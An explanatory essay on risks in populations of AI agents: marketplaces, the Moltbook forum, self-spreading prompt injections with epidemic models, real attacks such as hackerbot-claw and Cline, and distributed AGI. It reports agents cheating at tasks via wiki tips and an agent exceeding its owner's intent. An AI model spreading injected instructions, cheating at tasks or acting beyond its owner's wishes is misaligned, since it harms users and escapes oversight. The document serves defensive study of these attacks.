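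The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. The tricks included invented awards, fake customer numbers, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and prompt injection (text planted so that an agent mistakes it for an instruction). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks, but the strongest injection fooled it fairly often.

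These are mainly weaknesses of single agents that a market exposes. A tester could offer one agent three scripted proposals and measure how often it takes the first. But these weaknesses could also change how sellers compete. If buyers' agents reward speed, sellers have a reason to spend on faster replies instead of better food or lower prices, and slower sellers may lose their business. This would be selection pressure, as in the fishing boat example. Bansal and colleagues warn of a race for speed, but their experiment did not test it because the market was static and the businesses could not learn.

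All of the models in the study are more than a year old, and it seems easy to train agents to wait for a second offer. A marketplace could also solve the problem without better agents if it held all offers for a minute and delivered them together. The customers and businesses were synthetic, so nobody lost money on a bad purchase, and one research team ran every agent.

### Project Deal: stronger and weaker representatives

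In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. In December 2025, the employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the office's Slack, and closed deals without consulting the people they represented.

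Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and told the employees only afterwards which version's deals would be honored. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The honored version was one of the all-Opus ones. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

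Participants were broadly satisfied with their agents, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. This is direct evidence of benefit to users, although the participants were volunteers from an AI company spending money the company had given them. Anthropic also did not compare the agents with people trading for themselves. The agents had little information about their principals' tastes, and one bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

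People with the stronger model did better:

- In the mixed markets, participants with Opus completed about two more deals than participants with Haiku.
- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller.
- An Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer.

These differences are substantial, given that the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The result for the number of deals is the most reliable, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. The two price estimates are slightly less reliable, because they cover only items that sold, and Opus may have picked better opportunities.

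The instructions people gave their agents mattered much less than which model the agents ran on. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. The effect that remained after Anthropic controlled for those could have been chance. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less.

Participants did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results when they ranked them without knowing which model had produced them.

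That last comparison is too small to show that people could not tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant by the usual standard. The fairness ratings are more convincing, and they make sense because a person who sells a bike for $38 cannot know that another agent would have got $65. A marketplace operator could find out by comparing many deals, and would then have to decide whether to tell anyone.

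How much a Haiku user loses depends both on Haiku's weakness at bargaining, which tests against scripted traders could measure, and on which other agents are in the market. If every agent ran on Haiku, nobody would have a bargaining advantage from the model, but Anthropic did not test such a market.

Most of the price difference is a transfer from one person to another, so if everyone bought the stronger agent, the difference would largely cancel out and they would all be paying for a more expensive model. Each person still has a reason to upgrade whatever the others do, so this is a milder version of the dilemma of the two companies and the slow database. The extra deals are a better argument for stronger agents, because a deal that would not otherwise have happened can benefit both sides.

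Project Deal comes closer than the other experiments to a population with separate principals, since its participants wanted different things and kept what their agents bought. But Anthropic ran the whole market, supplied every agent and could have stopped it at any time. The traders were also colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice because he would see the others at work. Anthropic notes that companies competing for business would face different incentives and might learn to design offers that catch an agent's attention, as they already do with people.

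## Moltbook and OpenClaw: a public forum for agents with different owners

Moltbook, an internet forum where only AI agents may post, opened on 28 January 2026. Thousands of people have set up their own agents to interact there, whereas Anthropic ran every agent in Project Deal. Within days, the forum was famous for posts in which agents discussed their consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Researchers still disagree about how much of this the agents did by themselves.

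### How an agent gets onto the forum

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that people install on their own computers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025. OpenClaw works with a language model of the user's choice, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and can act in the user's email, calendar and other services. Users instruct it through a messaging app.

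OpenClaw can also act without being asked. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist. Users can add "skills", which are text files that explain how to do a particular job. Moltbook is one of these skills, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how it works:

1. The agent installs the skill and registers an account with a single request to Moltbook's server.
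2. Its owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X.
3. The agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist, as the skill instructs.
4. At each check, the agent downloads the latest instructions from Moltbook and follows them. It reads the feed, and may comment or write a post of its own.

Posts belong to topic communities called submolts, and agents can vote on them, much as people do on Reddit.

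The last step matters most for safety because thousands of agents with different owners take instructions from a file that none of those owners controls. A single edit to the file can reach all of them within about half an hour. Shared sources of information like this one can cause correlated failures.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a foundation now looks after OpenClaw, which reached version 2.0 in August. Meta bought Moltbook in March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that the forum is still running, but that the number of agents active each week has fallen by more than 90% from a peak near 124,000 during the launch. By early October, agents were writing about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of new agents were joining each day.

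### Counting the agents and their owners

Several groups have downloaded the forum's public posts. The largest collections are:

- De Marzo and colleagues: 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents, from 27 January to 6 October 2026.
- Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*: 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments by 183,565 agents, up to 31 July. They compared these with six months of Reddit from 2008, when its users had just gained the power to create communities.
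- Zerhoudi and colleagues: 1.31 million posts and 6.7 million comments, from 27 January to 9 March.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents soon after its launch, but by October only about an eighth that many had ever posted or commented. The security company Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each.

Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the forum had no bot farms, because all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents' profiles were linked to exactly one agent. The two counts cover different accounts, since Wiz included registrations that never led to a post. Some of the linked X accounts could also easily be throwaways that one person made to confirm many agents, since about 71% had neither a picture nor a description and the median number of followers was zero.

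There is also direct evidence of coordination. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in an early sample, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. One operator was probably running all four accounts.

### Shallow conversations and a great deal of spam

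Agents on Moltbook rarely hold conversations. In the first six weeks, 60% of posts received no comments. Where there were comments, nobody replied to them in 86% of threads, and 91% of authors never returned to comment under their own post. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 3.3% of links between commenters and authors went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% in studies of human platforms.

Longer discussions look a little better. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13% of threads with 25 to 99 comments were flat, and the typical thread was three replies deep. But bigger discussions were hardly any deeper than smaller ones.

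Much of the content is repetitive. About 63% of early posts were in one community, m/general, and 64% of those were automated messages for minting a cryptocurrency token. These messages made up about 40% of early posts across the forum. Spam was even more concentrated among comments. Fewer than 1% of posts attracted about half of the comments that De Marzo and colleagues stored.

With spam removed, activity on Moltbook followed several patterns familiar from human platforms. A few posts attracted most of the attention, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age. However, discussions with ten times as many comments got only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

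The similarities are weak evidence that the agents form a society. A feed that shows new posts first would make attention to a post fade with age even if every agent ignored the others. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) makes the related point that many agents reacting separately to the same prominent posts can superficially resemble social life.

### Do the agents influence each other?

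Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's communities have norms. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents during the first month and reported that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them.

Other results seem inconsistent with this. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities with enough posts to analyse covered nearly every topic, and that m/chess covered "everything except chess". Di Ciocco and colleagues found that the content of communities drifted further from their names over time, which did not happen on Reddit. Agents also don't seem to discourage bad behaviour. An automated classifier labelled some content as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and the ten accounts with the most such content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

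Agents can also converge without influencing each other, because many run on similar models and all download the same instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare the agents' behaviour before and after each change.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on what a new agent may do in its first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
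| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before each post, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, which told agents not to post "just because it's been a while" | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

These shifts are large, but there was no comparison group and the forum was already changing quickly. The week before the limits on new agents included the comment flood of 5 February, so activity would probably have fallen without the limits. The cryptocurrency ban looks even less effective, because cryptocurrency posts only fell from 40.5% of m/general to 35.7%, which implies that the number of other posts there fell by nearly 80% at the same time.

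The study concludes that hard limits change agents' behaviour and gentle advice does not. This is hard to reconcile with the March checklist, which was also only advice but which the study credits with halving the number of posts. A simpler reading is that agents tend to do what is on the checklist they run every half hour. If so, the company that writes the checklist has more influence over the agents than they have over each other.

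### Who wrote the posts?

The posts that made Moltbook famous have at least three possible explanations. The agents may have come up with them through their interactions, their owners may have told them what to post, or people may have written the posts themselves.

People could certainly post on Moltbook themselves. The forum at first had no way of checking that a poster was an agent, and a *Wired* journalist got in by copying the commands that agents use. In February it added a puzzle in garbled text that language models can solve faster than people, but a person can pass the puzzle to a model. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are no human users in the loop, while *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) says that it did not check for them.

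Li tried to tell the cases apart by timing, using 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the first two weeks. An agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, and human intervention should make those intervals less regular. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% scored as autonomous and 55% as human-influenced. None of six famous themes, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account.

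The trouble is that an agent can check the forum regularly without posting regularly. Suppose it decides afresh at each check whether to post, and does so with probability *p*. The number of checks between posts then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is

√(1 − *p*).

An agent that posts at one in ten of its checks scores 0.95 with no human involvement. It would have to post at more than three in four of its checks to score below 0.5.

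In the middle of Li's study, on 5 February, Moltbook also shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check for five days before the change and five days after would score about 1.24, which Li's method would class as human-influenced. Among the 100 busiest lasting accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 99 were irregular, including one with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is too fast for a person typing. They counted comments as well as posts, so the comparison with Li is inexact.

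Li mainly checked the method against a shutdown that began on 31 January, after which every owner had to reconnect their agent. Li writes in one passage that irregular accounts came back first, and takes this as confirmation, but writes in another that the regular agents resumed before human operators did. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. The 55% figure therefore deserves little weight.

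Tracing the famous posts one at a time gives better evidence about them. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from AI, found that several viral screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never been on Moltbook. His findings don't cover every strange post, but they are a good reason to distrust the ones that spread furthest.

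For most of the forum's activity, De Marzo and colleagues argue that the volume makes it implausible that people directed each interaction. This argument is convincing but limited, because a simple script can also produce volume, and owners still choose their agents' instructions and personalities.

The three explanations leave out Moltbook itself as a source of the posts' themes. Its skill file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day, and many agents wrote about "my human", which readers found striking. Other themes may come from the models' training data, which contains plenty of science fiction about machines becoming conscious.

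To show that an idea emerged among the agents, we would need evidence that they picked it up from one another and passed it on. Li found that about 91% of the content on the famous themes was in new posts rather than replies, which looks more like broadcasting than conversation. *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studies ideas that spread themselves between agents, roughly searched posts up to 18 March and found that apparent outbreaks ended soon after one or a few main accounts stopped posting. On present evidence, people were probably involved in many of the best-known posts, software produced most of the rest, and nobody has shown that the agents developed a culture of their own.

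### Security failures

The clearest harm on Moltbook was to the agents' owners. Within days of the launch, researchers found that anyone could read and change the forum's main database, which held 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Anyone with access to the tokens could take over any agent's account and post under its name. Moltbook secured the database within hours of a warning from the security company Wiz, and it reset the tokens. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site and had directed an AI assistant to build it.

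Leaving a database unprotected is a common mistake that would expose the users of any website. It was more serious on Moltbook because other agents read the posts, and some of them had access to their owners' email and files. An intruder who controlled a trusted account could have posted instructions for those agents to follow.

Agents also leaked secrets without anyone breaking in. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that public posts and comments contained login tokens and API keys, which let software use a paid or private service. An owner might never learn of the leak, because the agent can post while nobody is watching.

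OpenClaw has risks of its own. Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data out without telling the user. In version 2.0, the sandbox meant to isolate untrusted code is still off by default. An agent can also act in ways its owner doesn't expect, even without an attacker. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his OpenClaw agent to explore platforms for agents and later discovered that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches.

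### Conventions and tipping points in the laboratory

An experiment can show whether agents influence one another, which Moltbook's data cannot. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports one based on the naming game. Two agents from a group meet and each picks a word, trying to match the other. Each then meets another agent and uses its memory of past meetings to guess what that partner will say. No agent can see the whole group, and nobody is in charge.

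Groups of language-model agents settled on shared words in this way. They also developed collective biases, favouring some conventions over others even when individual agents showed no such preference in isolation. This is very direct evidence for the weak claim about isolated testing. For example, an agent might choose evenly between two words when it has no history but abandon one more readily after a failed meeting, which a test without any history would not detect.

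Committed minorities, which keep using a different word whatever the others do, could then overturn an established convention if they reached a certain size, called the critical mass. In similar experiments with people, the critical mass was about 25% of the group. Real-life estimates range from 0.3% for some changes in language and social behaviour to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

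A simple model shows why there is a threshold at all. Let a fraction *c* of agents always use the new word, and let every other agent use whichever word it heard more often in its last three meetings. If a share *x* of the population now uses the new word, the share at the next step is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

The expression in the second bracket is the chance of hearing the new word at least twice in three meetings. The new word stalls at about 17% of the population when *c* is 10%, but takes over completely when *c* is 12%. The tipping point is exactly one-ninth, or about 11%. If agents go by their last five meetings instead of three, the tipping point rises to about 16.5%.

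Language models may not follow either rule, so their thresholds have to be measured, and one model's threshold may be wrong for another. But the theoretical model shows how an attacker might benefit from accounts that are easy to create. Twelve percent of 10,000 active agents is 1,200 accounts. At Moltbook's early average of 88 accounts per person, 14 people could supply them, which is one reason to want proof of who is behind an account.

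Moltbook's agents are probably harder to move to a new convention than the naming game suggests. Agreement is the goal of that game, whereas an agent on a forum gains little from using the same words as others and rarely meets the same agent twice.

### What a forum and a laboratory can each show

On Moltbook, a popular post tends to have many upvotes and also to appear near the top, so it is hard to tell from observation which of the two attracts agents. *Agentic Microphysics*, by Pierucci and colleagues, reports a simulated experiment, modelled on Moltbook, that separated the two by shuffling 48 items at every visit. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions. Visible likes made some difference among those items, but many likes had no more effect than a few, and agents did not read items far down the list, however popular they were. Anyone who controls the ranking could therefore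 direct the attention of the whole population.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that observing an open platform can show that a pattern exists but cannot isolate its cause, because the platform's design, similar models, human intervention and timing all act at once. The dispute over Moltbook's authorship is an example. Researchers could not settle it even with nearly 20 million comments, and records of the instructions each owner gave would help far more than additional comments.

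An open forum is better than the experiments described so far for finding out what people will do with their agents. Those experiments had no owners who registered dozens of accounts, minted crypto tokens, or lost interest within a fortnight. They also had no forum operator who could rewrite every agent's checklist or leave every agent's login token in an open database. Researchers would have had to think of these things to include them.

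Moltbook is poor evidence of how often agents with different owners would fail at serious work, because most agents on the site had no job to do there. An owner loses almost nothing when an agent ignores replies to its posts, but would have a much stronger reason to notice and correct an agent that ignored replies from a supplier or a hospital, since that would soon cause trouble.

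## Malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent

Prompt injection diverted payments in Magentic Marketplace, and it could also have let an intruder on Moltbook direct other people's agents. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classifies it as social engineering because a third party misleads the model with planted instructions. If those instructions also get the agent to pass them on, the attack can reach agents that never saw the original page.

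### How an injection works and spreads

A language model receives its developer's rules, its principal's request and any email it opens as one stream of text. Developers mark which part is which and train models to give the rules priority, but the model still has to judge what counts as an instruction. An agent that reads "delete all the files" in an email may therefore delete them, whereas a database would only store the sentence.

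Most injections affect only the agent that reads them. An injection spreads if it also makes the agent reproduce the text somewhere that other agents will read it. There are four main routes:

- Messages: the agent includes the text in an email or chat message, and the recipient's agent reads it.
- Shared documents: the agent writes the text into a file, wiki or forum that other agents open later.
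- Memory: the agent saves the text in its own notes and acts on it again in later sessions. This reaches nobody new by itself, but it gives the agent more time to infect others.
- Code: the agent puts the text in a comment or settings file, where the coding agents of anyone who copies the project may read it.

Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* (2026) covers a wider range of attacks that manipulate an agent's surroundings. According to The Decoder, it sorts them by whether they target the agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the dynamics among several agents, or the human supervisor. The researchers compare the problem to altered traffic signs, which a self-driving car has to recognise and ignore. One of them, Franklin, says every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. These show that each type can work, but not how often it would work against agents in ordinary use.

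### When an attack grows

Suppose each compromised agent sends a malicious instruction to *c* others, and each of those obeys it and passes it on with probability *q*. Each compromised agent then compromises *cq* more on average. If *cq* is below 1, the attack dies out after compromising an average of 1/(1 − *cq*) agents, including the first. If *cq* is above 1, the attack can keep growing until it starts to run out of new agents.

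Let *z* be the share of the population that a growing attack eventually reaches. If every agent is equally likely to meet every other, an average agent receives the instruction *cz* times. The chance that it never accepts is exp(−*cqz*), and the agents that never accept make up the remaining share, so

1 − *z* = exp(−*cqz*).

| Contacts, *c* | Acceptance, *q* | *cq* | Eventual reach |
|---|---|---|---|
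| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 2 agents on average |
| 30 | 3% | 0.9 | 10 agents on average |
| 30 | 5% | 1.5 | 58% of the population |
| 30 | 10% | 3.0 | 94% of the population |

With 30 contacts, the attack can therefore reach most of the population even though each agent refuses 95% of the time. It may still die out early by chance, with a probability of about 40% if it starts from one agent and about 1% if it starts from five.

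A test of a single agent can measure *q* but not *c*, which depends on how people have connected the agents. The same agent can therefore be safe in one population and unsafe in another. This supports the weak claim about isolated testing but not the strong one, because a low enough *q* in every agent would stop the attack.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections hidden in outside content. If instructions that copy themselves succeeded the other 2.87% of the time, an attack would grow once each compromised agent reached 35 others. The true success rate, *q*, could be lower, because the agent has to both obey the text and pass it on, or higher, because a real attacker would use the most effective text available.

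The number of contacts, *c*, is the number of different agents contacted, so repeated messages to the same agent raise only *q*, the chance of acceptance. An agent that tries ten others three times each raises *q* from 5% to about 14%, which brings *cq* to 1.4.

The calculation also assumes that each agent decides independently, which is unlikely if the agents share a model, for the same reason that their failures are correlated. Suppose 5% of the texts an attacker might write work on nearly every copy of a model, and the rest work on none. The attacker can test texts on a private copy and send one that works. For that text *q* is close to 1, so two contacts per agent would be enough for the attack to spread. If instead 5% of agents accept every text and the other 95% accept none, *cq* is still 1.5 at the start, but the attack reaches only about 3% of the population.

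An attack spreads more easily when some agents have many more contacts than others. Suppose 990 agents have 8 contacts each and ten hubs have 208 each. If every agent had the average of 10 contacts and *q* were 5%, *cq* would be 0.5 and the attack should die out. But a hub is 26 times as likely as an ordinary agent to receive the instruction, and it then sends it to 26 times as many others. The relevant number of contacts is therefore the average of *c*² divided by the average of *c*, which is 49.6, and *cq* becomes about 2.5. The attack would reach nearly all of the hubs and about 11% of all the agents. Protecting only the ten hubs would bring *cq* down to 0.4 or less.

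### From Morris II to current models

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a self-copying prompt called Morris II, after the worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. They tested it on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open model LLaVA, according to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. The prompt made a model repeat the malicious input in its output, which could then carry it to another agent. Later that year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that instructions could also spread through direct messages between models. *Mind Viruses* points out that in these early attacks the surrounding software did the copying, because a shared memory stored incoming text word for word.

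The *Mind Viruses* experiments, published in August 2026, tested whether agents would choose to pass ideas on. In the first experiment, six agents worked on a programming project. One of them, the carrier, had an idea to spread and could only send messages. Another language model had written many versions of the idea, and the researchers kept those that spread best. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread fairly easily. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the carrier could contact only one agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

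The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an instruction survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. The researchers tried four instructions, ranging from planting an advertisement to deleting the user's files. All four spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

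Infected agents spread the instruction far more often when they saved it in the file that defines their personality, which they read at the start of every session. Most infected agents (88%) did this, and they infected 55% of the agents they met. The others infected only 17%. The average across all infected agents is about 50%, so an attack would grow if each infected agent met more than two others. For agents that used the personality file, 23% of meetings failed because the infected agent didn't pass the instruction on, and 22% failed because the partner didn't take it up.

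These figures are for texts tuned to the two models, and they don't carry over well to other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly as well, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku. Agents with work to do spread the instructions less, often because they focused on the work and forgot the instructions. The same methods also failed in a local copy of Moltbook, where agents were more suspicious of posts and the instructions got lost among unrelated posts.

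Instructions also change as agents retell them. In the *Mind Viruses* chains, ideas often became blander. For example, a message about the rights of AI systems became a general invitation to take other minds seriously. *AgentWorm* (2026), which tested attacks on OpenClaw-type agents, likewise found that rewording weakened an instruction and limited how many agents it could pass through. Making agents summarise incoming messages before acting on them might slow an attack, although a good summary could preserve the instruction.

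In June 2026, OpenAI found self-copying injections that worked on its own models, and it disclosed them in September. Some were discovered by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train its models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the injections worked through email, files and code comments on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and through the workplace chat service Slack on GPT-5.5. In one example, an agent copied an email's hidden instruction into its reply to the sender. All of this took place in simulation, and OpenAI's published examples show one agent copying the text, not the text spreading through a chain of agents.

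OpenAI said it published the finding because the type of attack was new. That somewhat overstates its novelty, since researchers had demonstrated self-copying prompts two years earlier. More worrying, an automated search found working examples against much more recent models.

### Attacks on other organisations' agents

Prompt injection has also occurred outside the laboratory. In February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public code repositories. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. One target was Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog employees Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes the attack.

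Datadog uses an agent built on Claude to assign incoming bug reports to the right team. On 27 February, hackerbot-claw filed two reports containing instructions for that agent to relabel every open report and change the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Both times, Claude identified the text as an attack and continued sorting reports.

About two hours earlier, the same account had broken into another Datadog repository through an ordinary flaw in an automated script. It ran its own code and added a harmless change on a separate branch. Datadog's permission settings protected the main version of the code, and no secrets leaked. Elsewhere, the campaign stole credentials that let it change code, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026). The claim that the attacker was autonomous comes from its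 own profile, so a person may have directed some or all of the campaign.

An injection did succeed that month against Cline, an AI coding assistant, as The Next Web reports in *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Attackers hid instructions in the title of a bug report, which was processed by Cline's agent for sorting such reports. This let them steal the token for publishing Cline's software and release a rogue version. Over eight hours, that version installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 developers' systems without their consent.

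The Cline attack spread from one organisation to thousands of other people's computers through ordinary software distribution. The injected text had to fool only one agent and did not copy itself. An attacker with access to such a distribution channel has little need for a self-copying instruction.

Agents have also used a public site to pass each other text that no attacker planted. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programmers' wiki, where they left each other tips on cheating at their tasks. These agents all had the same owner.

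Injection attempts against deployed agents seem to be fairly common by now. Microsoft (2026) observed them in public repositories that used AI tools from several suppliers. But when OpenAI disclosed its findings in September, it had seen no sign of self-copying injections in a real security incident, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The spread of a malicious instruction through a chain of agents with different owners has therefore been shown only in the laboratory.

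### Lowering acceptance and contacts

Developers can lower *q* by training models to refuse malicious instructions. GPT-Red, an AI that OpenAI uses to attack its own models, finds successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI trains its models on these attacks, and the training now includes self-copying ones. But the company has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

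Persistent attackers make this harder. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of fooling Claude Opus 4.6 at least once. The estimate is 40.7% for Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% for Haiku 4.5 after ten attempts. Agents can stop an attack from growing without refusing every time, but well-connected agents have to refuse very reliably. With even mixing, an email assistant that writes to 500 people would need a *q* below 0.2% to keep the attack from growing.

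Warning agents takes much less effort than retraining them. *Mind Viruses* reports that adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them. A search for texts that got around the warning failed, but the search was fairly simple, so a more skilled attacker might succeed. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the self-spreading instruction.

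Operators can lower *c* by limiting how many messages an agent sends, requiring a person to approve bulk messages, or quarantining compromised agents. For example, if each compromised agent would contact 30 others and *q* is 5%, disconnecting each one after it has contacted 10 lowers *cq* from 1.5 to 0.5.

Limiting outgoing messages and resetting infected agents are both harder when agents have different owners. Limits on outgoing messages mostly protect other people's agents, so an owner has less reason to accept the inconvenience. *Mind Viruses* warns that once an instruction has spread widely, operators have to reset most of the infected agents at once, or the remaining ones will reinfect the rest. A company can do that with its own agents, but nobody can order thousands of separate owners to do it.

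Another defence is to separate data from instructions. A shop's agent could send the buyer's agent only a price, a size and a delivery date, in fixed fields that can't hold free text. This works for narrow jobs, but many useful agents have to act on what other people write. For example, an email asking to move a meeting is both information and a request. Proof of the sender's identity would help an agent decide which requests to carry out, though not if an attacker has compromised a trusted sender's agent.

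Hamsen and colleagues also recommend limiting the damage. An agent that reads strangers' text should have only the tools its job requires and no access to secrets, and other software should treat its output as untrusted. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) found that reading can be more dangerous than writing, so limiting what agents can write is not enough.

### Is this ordinary computer security?

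Much of this advice would be familiar to any security engineer. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* traces both Morris II and the 1988 worm to a failure to keep data separate from instructions. The Datadog attack also supports the view that these are ordinary computer security problems, since the successful break-in used a conventional flaw and conventional permissions contained it.

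The main difference is that a programmer can rule out a whole class of attack by fixing a flawed script, whereas training a model only makes it less likely to follow malicious instructions, and nobody can list the ones that still work. Security teams have experience with a similar weakness, because some employees will always fall for phishing emails. Companies therefore restrict what each account can do. But employees differ in what fools them, while thousands of agents running on the same model might all follow the same malicious message.

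## Distributional AGI Safety: a plan for general capability spread over many agents

Connected agents can pass on malicious instructions, but they can also pool skills and information, so a group may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) considers the extreme case, in which a group of agents reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any single system does. It defines AGI as a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. The paper proposes four layers of defence for a large, closely connected network of agents, which did not exist when it was published.

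### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Patchwork AGI is general capability that arises from many specialised agents together, though none of them has it alone. Similarly, a research institute can solve problems too broad for any one scientist. A market can solve such problems without anyone organising it, because prices carry information between traders who never meet.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report. Agent A takes the request and splits it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D runs code to find trends. Agent A then writes the summary. If each agent has only its own skill, the group can produce a report that no member could produce alone. They hypothesize that enough arrangements like this, covering enough kinds of work, would amount to AGI.

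The economic argument for expecting many specialised agents is that the most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers compete to supply them. The software around a model also makes the agent more specialised, because routines that help it with tax returns may get in the way of other work.

However, a buyer also has to count the cost of using a specialist. Suppose a top model charges $1 for a job and a specialist charges 10 cents. Hiring the specialist makes sense only if finding it, briefing it and checking its work costs less than 90 cents. If the top model's price falls to 15 cents, those extra costs must stay below 5 cents. Such prices do fall. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 costs less than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists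 may still be slightly cheaper, but a slightly lower price matters only if the extra costs are close to zero.

Protocols such as MCP and A2A make it easier to connect agents, and "Distributional AGI Safety" suggests that their spread may do as much to produce general capability as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will grow slowly, as the use of electricity did, if connecting agents stays difficult, but it could grow faster than anyone can build the defences if connecting them becomes almost effortless.

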